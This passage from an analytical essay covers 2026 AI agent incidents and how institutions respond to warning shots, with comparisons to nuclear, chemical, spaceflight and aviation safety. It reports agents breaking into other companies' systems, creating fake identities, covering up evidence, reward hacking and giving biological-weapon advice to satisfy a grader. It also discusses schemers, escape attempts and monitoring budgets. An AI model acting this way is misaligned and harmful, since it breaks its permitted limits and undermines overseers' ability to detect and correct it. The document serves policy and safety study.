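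In September Anthropic published the results of a far larger search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. It found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into other people's systems in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. This was the first of the break-ins, about six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The spring security drive had not covered the outside tests where the problem was, and OpenAI's accident led Anthropic to check them.

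Others soon reported similar behaviour. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions, including attempts to create fake identities online, in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Meta disclosed a case of its own on August 6. Disclosure had become easier once OpenAI and Anthropic had gone first, because a company reporting an escape in August would not be the only one to have done so.

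### Who had to do what

Staff and politicians responded just as quickly, but little of what they produced was binding.

| Response | Date in 2026 | What it called for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 28 | US support for tools to pace AI development | None |
| House subcommittee's letter to OpenAI | August 3 | A briefing from Sam Altman | A request |
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general | August 3 | Preservation of evidence | A demand, with legal risk for destroying records |
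| Statement by three state lawmakers | September 4 | A pacing agreement between companies | None |
| Letters from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | September | Written answers | Requests with deadlines |
| White House Accord | September 29 | Safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |

The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and two of Anthropic's co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

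The July incident can't explain all of this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the momentum for a slowdown back to April, and on June 4 Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The letter's central argument, that a company slowing down alone risks losing to those that don't, was also older than the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts proposed something like nuclear arms control, with checks that everyone was complying.

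The attorneys general, all Republicans, accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental AI without reasonable controls. Their letter wasn't a court order, but a company that destroys records after such a warning can face penalties in a later lawsuit. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent Altman 16 questions to answer by October 1. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for answers to a separate letter by September 24, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents on September 30. The same month, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought an AI safety law was unlikely before the November election.

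KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had led their states' AI safety laws, called the agents' behaviour a warning shot. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Lawmakers can also pass laws, but a state can't easily impose an agreement on an industry that spans several states and countries.

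The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 3) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety teams, so for them the accord mainly adds the auditors. How useful the auditors are will depend on what the companies let them see and whether they can publish their findings.

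The federal government had used much stronger powers before July. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Anthropic then had to switch off for everyone, including its own staff. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the government acted after Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards against hacking. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a common scale for grading such weaknesses. Around the same time, OpenAI held back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

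The most forceful federal action of the summer came after a failed safeguard that had caused no known harm, while the break-in at Hugging Face led to letters and voluntary commitments. This may be because the government could use export controls to address the worry that foreign hackers would get hold of a powerful model. It had no equally convenient power to make a company monitor its own tests. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which seeks an injunction and penalties, could still produce a binding order.

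### The argument over warning shots

Many people who worry about AI have assumed that governments and companies will act once something goes badly but not fatally wrong. For that to work, a visible failure has to come before a catastrophe, and someone has to notice and report it. Powerful people then have to believe that it reveals a danger and make real sacrifices in response, and their response has to address the cause. People have disputed whether each step will happen, and events in 2026 provide some evidence on all of them.

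AI failures have so far been visible enough to serve as a warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that there might be no useful warning, because an AI with hostile aims might behave well while it was weak and turn on people only when it was strong enough to win. But the July agents wrote down their plans and made a mess that several companies could trace. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, METR had found agents much weaker at stealth than at programming, and concluded that they couldn't hide a large unauthorised operation from a company that was actively looking for one.

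This is good news only about present models. Bostrom's argument concerns systems that are better at hiding, so a clumsy failure by a weaker model can't refute it. Outside investigators of the July break-in found agents experimenting with false records, and in October METR warned that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The clear warnings may come during a fairly short period when models can cause trouble but are still bad at concealing it.

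**Someone notices and reports the incident.** Even two of the companies that look hardest for incidents were slow to notice them. Anthropic overlooked a break-in for about seven months, and OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack only after the agents attacked OpenAI itself.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests of models' abilities and 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. METR graded each case on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR thought routine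 monitoring could have caught every case if companies had used it.

METR first published this collection about two months before the break-in. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that their agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small operation without human permission. OpenAI still ran its July tests without monitors, despite this public and specific warning.

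Of the 24 public cases on the list, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split mostly reflects how much each company publishes, so the list is a poor guide to which company has the worst models. METR also can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

In *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*, an interview recorded in February 2025, Shlegeris said he expected people who were very sceptical of misalignment to stay fairly sceptical even after a company caught a model trying to escape. They could always reply that "AIs do weird stuff sometimes."

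Sceptics needn't be irrational to do this. Suppose an escape is 20 times as likely if current training methods produce dangerously misaligned models as it is if they don't. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the escape = odds before it × 20.

Someone who gave the worrying hypothesis a 30% chance before the escape, as in Shlegeris's own example, should move to about 90%. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 should move to about 2%. If the second person thinks a badly designed test explains most of what happened, and that the escape is therefore only twice as likely if the worrying hypothesis is true, they should move to 0.2%. Both people have updated on the evidence but still disagree about whether to stop.

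Some people did explain the incident away in July. Jake Williams, a security researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that he strongly suspected an ordinary failure of OpenAI's controls. Others have long suspected that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. Anthropic at first described its own three cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). A month later it also identified two alignment failures. The models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A closer look therefore weakened the comforting explanation, which is the reverse of what a pessimist would predict.

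*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that whether people believe a warning depends heavily on how it is presented. The July incidents got public attention partly because the companies stressed their importance. By contrast, the Mythos escape was described deep in a 244-page system card, and lesser-known security firms announced the Mexican breach. The essay concludes that people should plan how to bring important incidents to public attention.

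The espionage campaign fits this theory poorly. Anthropic announced it prominently, newspapers put it on their front pages, and within a month the urgency had gone. Good presentation may be necessary, but it clearly wasn't enough. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that incidents instead have a cumulative effect. He thought the Hugging Face break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American regulators. On this view, the espionage campaign also made the next event harder to dismiss.

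A developer might not slow down or withdraw its AI even after a serious incident. Shlegeris raised this doubt in 2024, in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagined a company whose AI did most of its research and one day tried to take unmonitored control of the company's computers. He thought staff who wanted to carry on would have plenty of arguments, including that competitors were close behind.

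Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers what a company should do after catching a schemer, a model that secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Shlegeris allows that even a responsible company might keep using a known schemer if this greatly reduced the danger from other companies' AIs. He guesses that continuing would add one to five times the risk the company had run before it caught the model, since each failed attempt teaches the company how to catch the next. But he thinks a reasonable company should at least disclose the discovery and halt nearly all use of every model of similar or greater ability, resuming only if independent experts judge that resuming is the best way to reduce risk.

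The 2026 record supports about half of his prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused particular activities but kept their products, and each decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer and again in September, and it locked away the research model that had led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part, stayed in use. Anthropic paused tests and training environments but didn't announce the withdrawal of Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5.

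However, the July incident differed somewhat from the case Shlegeris had in mind. The agents were in a hacking test with their usual safeguards off, and were trying to raise their score. A company that caught its model seeking power during ordinary work would have a much stronger reason to withdraw it, but would probably also depend on that model far more than OpenAI depended on an unreleased one in July.

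**The response addresses the cause.** A company can fix the sandbox but leave the model just as likely to try to break out. METR's proposal for independent investigations, published a week after OpenAI's disclosure, mainly addresses this problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, deeper studies of the worst ones.

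Such a study would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and ask whether the company's planned fix would remove it. The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, the company would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so a narrower first report might come sooner.

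The outside investigation at OpenAI met only some of these conditions. Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR would get all the transcripts and some ability to run the models. That review would meet more of the conditions.

Anthropic also ran its own version of the training experiment. It trained a model on 80 real RL environments that rewarded cheating or could be cheated. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several models Anthropic has released. This makes flawed training a plausible cause of the summer's incidents, but it doesn't show that flawed training was the main cause, because the flaws were much more concentrated in the experiment than they are in ordinary training.

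### Why some incidents changed more than others

The amount of harm explains surprisingly little about which incidents changed company practice. The Mexican breach affected vastly more people than the break-in at Hugging Face, and a few days of flattery from GPT-4o brought a quicker response than two teenagers' deaths. An outside victim isn't enough to bring about change, and GPT-4o and Sydney suggest that a company may act without an identifiable victim. A victim can still matter by making an incident public. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet.

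A vivid story gets attention. Altman said the July incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But Sydney and Grok were also vivid, and the changes that followed them were shallow or short-lived. A credible source helps people accept that an incident happened, but the espionage campaign had a credible source and still faded.

Legal exposure probably explains much of the response to the suicides, but it can't explain the first steps in July 2026. OpenAI had blocked the hacking tests by July 20 and Anthropic stopped its own on July 23, well before the letters of August 3. The threat of lawsuits may have had more influence on what came later, including how the companies described their mistakes.

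The availability of a remedy seems to best explain why some responses were so quick. Microsoft could shorten conversations, OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o, and in July both OpenAI and Anthropic could stop a test and extend monitoring they already had. No similarly simple fix would have stopped a patient criminal from splitting an attack into innocent-looking requests. Yet OpenAI's monitors had existed long before July, and two employees had reportedly asked for better monitoring of tests. The remedy made a quick response possible, but it took the incident to persuade executives to commit resources to it.

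Who was responsible for an incident may also affect how much a company changes. The Mexican and espionage cases each had a human attacker to blame. In July, OpenAI's own agents, running on its own computers, attacked Hugging Face without being told to. A company in that position can't solve the problem by banning a customer. This would also help explain why Anthropic did so much after finding three fairly small break-ins of its own, but so little after an earlier, far larger theft carried out with its model's help.

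These explanations are tentative because the cases are few and the possible causes tend to occur together. Five factors that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, but this comparison has only eight incidents. Models also became more capable between 2023 and 2026, so the later incidents might have worried people more whatever their details. The selection also favours incidents that somebody publicised. METR's larger catalogue records what the agents did, but not what the companies changed afterwards. Researchers could test these explanations properly if companies logged both, including the incidents after which they changed nothing.

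## What accidents changed in nuclear power, spaceflight and chemicals

Older industries have had more accidents than AI has, and researchers have had decades to see which of the resulting changes lasted. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew about the hazards before disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Challenger, but that organisations didn't act for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the common idea that these disasters were freak events.

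### Three Mile Island and the utilities' own inspectors

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators believed from misleading instrument readings that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared historical warning shots.

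Much the same thing had happened 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. That reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake could be very serious elsewhere, and asked them to send operators clear instructions. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, found that the engineer had written the memo 13 months before the accident and that operators had received no new instructions.

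After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, tightened its rules on training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years to watch the staff at work and grade the plant. The teams include experienced people on loan from other utilities. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it shows the grades to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting. The head of a badly run utility therefore has to face peers whose businesses that utility is putting at risk.

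Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than 100 interviews to explain why the utilities accepted this. Another meltdown at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. They also shared some of the financial risk, because US law requires the owners of every reactor to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The limit was $5 million per reactor in 1979, and Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

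INPO had the backing of the NRC, which could close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. The NRC's power mattered a great deal at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a plant INPO had criticised for years without getting its owner to fix it. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for new management, and the two top executives left in 1988.

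Rees thought INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He may be right, but the NRC was tightening its rules during the same years, and there were no American utilities outside INPO to compare with. Progress was also uneven. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's critical report, reported that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing from at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of the underlying problems resolved as early as 1978. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how Congress turned against strict enforcement in the 1990s.

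In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the early warning in 1977, found that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that revealed the hole, and INPO hadn't caught the problem either.

### Bhopal and a programme without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

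The industry responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. The main US trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989, and chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. American members accepted ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size. As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outside check was required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

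King and Lenox tested whether membership made companies cleaner. They followed about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using a public register of toxic emissions that Congress had created after Bhopal. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then compared every plant with others of its kind:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type.

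Suppose a plant emits 130 units when similar plants emit 100, and 110 the next year when similar plants emit 90. King and Lenox would count this as a relative improvement because the plant went from 30 units above expected emissions to 20.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. But most members had joined at the start, so that comparison relied on the few companies that joined late or left. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

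The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace, perhaps because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members could also point to the programme when accused of carelessness, which may have reduced the pressure on them.

This research measured routine pollution because serious accidents are too rare to compare in this way. A member might have made an accident like Bhopal less likely without improving its pollution score.

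Responsible Care later became stricter. In 2002 an industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping to reform the programme. He concludes that effective programmes usually face an outside threat, from campaigners or possible regulation, and often use independent inspectors.

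### How NASA got used to its warnings

NASA lost two space shuttles to faults that its engineers had been watching for years. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second flight, in 1981. They studied it, decided that enough rubber remained, and recommended that flights continue. More damage followed, and each safe return made a little more of it seem acceptable.

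On January 27, 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, because cold might stop the boosters' O-rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules and hadn't knowingly taken undue risks with the crew's lives. A company therefore can't prevent the problem just by punishing people who break the rules.

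After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, which never failed again. But the agency treated a different fault the same way. Pieces of insulating foam kept falling off the shuttle's fuel tank, although the specifications didn't allow any debris that could hit the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. NASA had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam punched a hole in Columbia's wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing another crew of seven.

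The Columbia accident board's staff reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. The board concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. NASA had set up a new safety office after the Challenger accident, but much of its safety staff still depended on funding from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

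OpenAI's staff may have begun to make the same mistake as NASA by June 27, 2026, when they judged that an alert about their agents didn't require stopping a test. But the first known message between agents had been sent only about six weeks earlier, whereas NASA flew with damaged O-rings for more than four years.

### Why near misses reassure people

A run of safe flights feels like strong evidence, and often isn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. Over its whole history the shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two, or about 1.5%. If every flight carried that risk, the chance of getting through the first 24 without a loss was

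0.985²⁴ ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

Under the managers' estimate, the chance of 24 safe flights was almost 100%. That was only about 1.4 times the chance under the higher estimate of risk, so the flights were very weak evidence that the shuttle was more than 1,000 times safer.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge near misses. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which luck prevented the failure. People rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both much more highly than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They seemed to feel safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. If that is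 right, showing managers the correct statistics may not be enough to change their decisions.

The way people describe a near miss can reverse its effect on how much risk they take. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) describes later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. OpenAI described the July 2026 break-in in both ways, calling it a warning shot but also the product of a rare and unexpected combination of events.

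A study of NASA described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the project seemed important.

Surfing Complexity's *You’re missing your near misses* (2025) guesses that no technology company puts as much work into a near miss as into a real outage. Software companies have far too many near misses to study them all, and staff can't rank them by damage because there wasn't any. AI developers have this problem on a larger scale, with millions of transcripts to search. They would have to rank events by what an agent tried to do or which barrier it got past.

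### Learning, and then forgetting

Vivid cases such as Columbia can't show how often organisations learn from failure. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, related the outcomes of rocket launches around the world to the number of successes and failures each organisation had already had. Past failures improved later performance more than past successes did, and the knowledge from failures faded more slowly. Desai advised organisations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major ones (*Study shows failure better teacher than success*, 2010).

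But the statistical method may have produced some of this result. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the rocket study among several that used a similar approach, then applies that approach to random data. Its simulated organisation made 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of experience. Since nothing could be learned, a sound test should have reported a significant effect only about 5% of the time, but the standard test reported one about half the time.

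The flaw comes from using a running count of failures. The attempts between one failure and the next form a string of successes that, by definition, ends in a failure. Within each string, failure seems to grow more likely as successes accumulate. After the failure, the count rises by one and a new string of successes begins, which makes it look as if people learned from the failure.

The same work used a safer method to test whether the outcome of one liver transplant affected the next few. It found little sign that surgical teams learned from failures, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another more likely. The rocket result is therefore much weaker evidence than it first seemed. This doesn't prove that rocket builders failed to learn, because the work didn't reanalyze the launch data and extra controls can weaken the flaw.

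Organisations can also learn and then forget. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed this idea from NASA's two accidents and tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards they applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to innovation. They also ran more drug tests and published more articles on new clinical trials, which the researchers took as attention to safety. The shift towards safety faded over time.

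These measures are indirect, since a company that has just lost a profitable drug may file fewer patents because it has less money, and may run the extra tests because a regulator demands them. Still, the reasons the researchers give for forgetting would apply to almost any company: experienced staff leave, new executives arrive, investors grow impatient, and a long period without errors makes people complacent. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 came only two months after the break-in, so it is too early to tell whether the company will be as careful in two years.

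Companies may also learn the wrong lesson. *Driven to Distraction* calls the evidence on learning from failure conflicting, and argues that failures caused by human error leave an organisation little attention for other problems. At Three Mile Island, a company that looked only at the operators' mistake would have overlooked the memo that could have prevented that mistake.

### How aviation learns without a disaster

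In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board makes warnings harder to ignore. It investigates crashes and some serious near misses. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can't impose fines or rules, but the government must answer its recommendations. Courts can't use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it easier for the board to state a cause plainly. METR's proposal for AI incidents also relies on independent investigators, though they wouldn't have the board's legal powers to obtain evidence.

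The other institution collects reports of events that most people would never hear about. In December 1974 the pilots of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

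In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends alerts. A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received well over a million reports. A single good report can reveal a hazard, but because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is.

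*How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023) argues that AI needs a near-miss reporting system because existing lists of AI incidents rely on media reports. The suggested model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). An AI version would need engineers to report on their own employers. With such a system, the employees who saw OpenAI's agents using a message board in May 2026 could have told people outside their team, and perhaps other companies, without first proving that the event was serious. However, AI engineers' reports would often contain trade secrets, which pilots' reports rarely do, so someone would have to remove those as well as the names.

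### Where the comparison with AI holds

Four conditions recur in these histories: an accident at one company hurts the others, someone can punish a careless company, outsiders inspect the work, and people know of a remedy.

| Case | Shared cost | Power to punish | Outside inspection | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear utilities after 1979 | Reputation, legal liability and insurance | NRC could close a plant | INPO and the NRC | Better training and instructions |
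| US chemical companies in the 1990s | Reputation | Expulsion from the programme, never used | Not required by the programme | Cleaner processes, but no targets |
| NASA after Challenger | None, as a single agency | Congress controlled its budget | Safety staff too dependent on the programme | A new joint for the O-rings, but no full cure for the foam |
| US airlines | Public trust in flying | FAA can ground aircraft | Independent crash investigators | Often a change to equipment or procedures |

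There are too few cases to tell which condition matters most, but shared reputation wasn't enough for the chemical industry. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. They say INPO also benefited from dealing with fewer companies than the chemical association did, and from regulation that limited competition between those companies.

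A known remedy also matters when governments have to agree. The Option Space points out that countries completed two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, largely because an existing international agency could draft them. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer came after DuPont, a leading maker of the chemicals that damage it, had developed profitable substitutes. The Fukushima accident in 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding plan.

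Frontier developers meet these conditions only in part. An accident at one company can damage every developer's reputation, but the others don't have to help pay for it, and a competitor may gain customers. The White House accord's promised auditors could become informed outsiders, but they won't have the NRC's power to close a plant. Companies know some remedies, such as monitoring tests and sealing sandboxes, but nobody yet knows how to train a highly capable model that reliably won't try to escape.

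AI has even fewer leading companies than nuclear power had, which should make it easier for them to agree on rules and notice who breaks them. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, while most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so a utility could share a safety lesson or close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to another. The small number of frontier developers also limits what researchers can learn, because a comparison like King and Lenox's needs hundreds of companies.

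The comparison is also weak because AI models change much faster than reactors. A reactor runs for decades with much the same design, so a lesson still applies ten years later. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra after little more than two months. An inspector who came every two years, as INPO's do, would miss whole generations of models, and a remedy that worked on one might fail on the next. Inspectors would need to work inside the companies continuously or check the systems that all models pass through.

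The most serious difference is the size of the worst case. After Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the shuttle accidents, regulators, investigators and competitors could study what had happened and try again. An AI catastrophe on the scale that some researchers fear might leave nobody to do this. Developers would therefore have to learn from small failures and near misses, even though experiments by Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people tend to find such events reassuring.

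## What a small team with a small budget can achieve

OpenAI's response to the July break-in needed executives' agreement, a lot of compute and weeks of delay. In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* asked what safety-minded staff could do with almost none of these.

Shlegeris imagines a company with ten employees who are really worried about catastrophic misalignment. The company as a whole sometimes talks about the dangers of AI but doesn't take misalignment very seriously. Like many start-ups, it lets people do whatever they can manage, which gives the ten some freedom, but they have little political capital. Shlegeris thinks all they can do is make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

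Their safety measures therefore have to use little compute and make very little work for anyone else. If a measure makes another team's job harder, the company will drop it. The team of ten can still build something complicated, as long as no one else has to deal with the complexity.

A small team has the same three tasks that a responsible company would. It can gather concrete evidence of danger, which might persuade its company to spend more on safety. It can apply safeguards that make a model less likely to escape or do other serious harm. It can also do alignment research, aiming for a model that it would be as comfortable as possible trusting to take over some of the team's own decisions.

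Evidence may be the least dependable of these for a team without power. Before July, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its tests, but got no new security measures. Safeguards the team can apply itself don't require persuading executives.

### How much compute they could get

Shlegeris sometimes imagined the team having 3% of the company's compute. In the discussion under the post, the person who had persuaded him to raise the figure to 3% explained the reasoning. Ten people would be 1% of a company with 1,000 researchers, so 1% of the compute was a natural starting point. The team could get more because the company would have other reasons to grant some of its requests. For instance, managers might want to monitor employees' use of models even if they didn't care about misalignment.

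Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but lowered his estimate to about 0.3%. He reasoned that a safety team needs less compute than the people training large models, and that the company would presumably think the team's work less useful than the alternatives.

The table applies these shares to Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips. The last column is based on the assumptions that the team uses its whole share for monitoring, that monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the work being monitored (OpenAI's estimate), and that 30% of the company's compute needs monitoring.

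| Share of compute | H100-equivalents | For each of the ten | Part of the work they could monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 51,000 | 5,100 | 50% |
| 1% | 17,000 | 1,700 | 17% |
| 0.3% | 5,100 | 510 | 5% |

Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, and the numbers support this. The promised 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would have been about 20,600 H100-equivalents, less than half of 3% of its 2025 computing power. Even 0.3% is about what Superalignment would have had in 2025 if OpenAI had spread the promised computing power evenly over four years. Superalignment got much less than it was promised despite the company's official backing, so 3% looks too high for a team the company mostly ignores.

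Shah didn't think the exact figure mattered much, because a team could do useful work with 0.3%. He is clearly right about small experiments, since few academic groups have anything like 5,100 of these chips. But that share may not be enough to read everything the company's models do. The team could make it go further by first running a check that uses less compute, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, or by reading only the riskiest work.

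### Whether any useful measure leaves other people alone

Shah's larger objection was that "approximately zero useful things" could be done without making other people's work harder. He also thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating the complexity of the systems a company runs. One reply was that Shah was thinking too much about Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten people would mainly work on models used inside the company. Another participant agreed with Shah, arguing that people at a busy company treat anything that barely works as finished and won't risk breaking it unless they get something in return.

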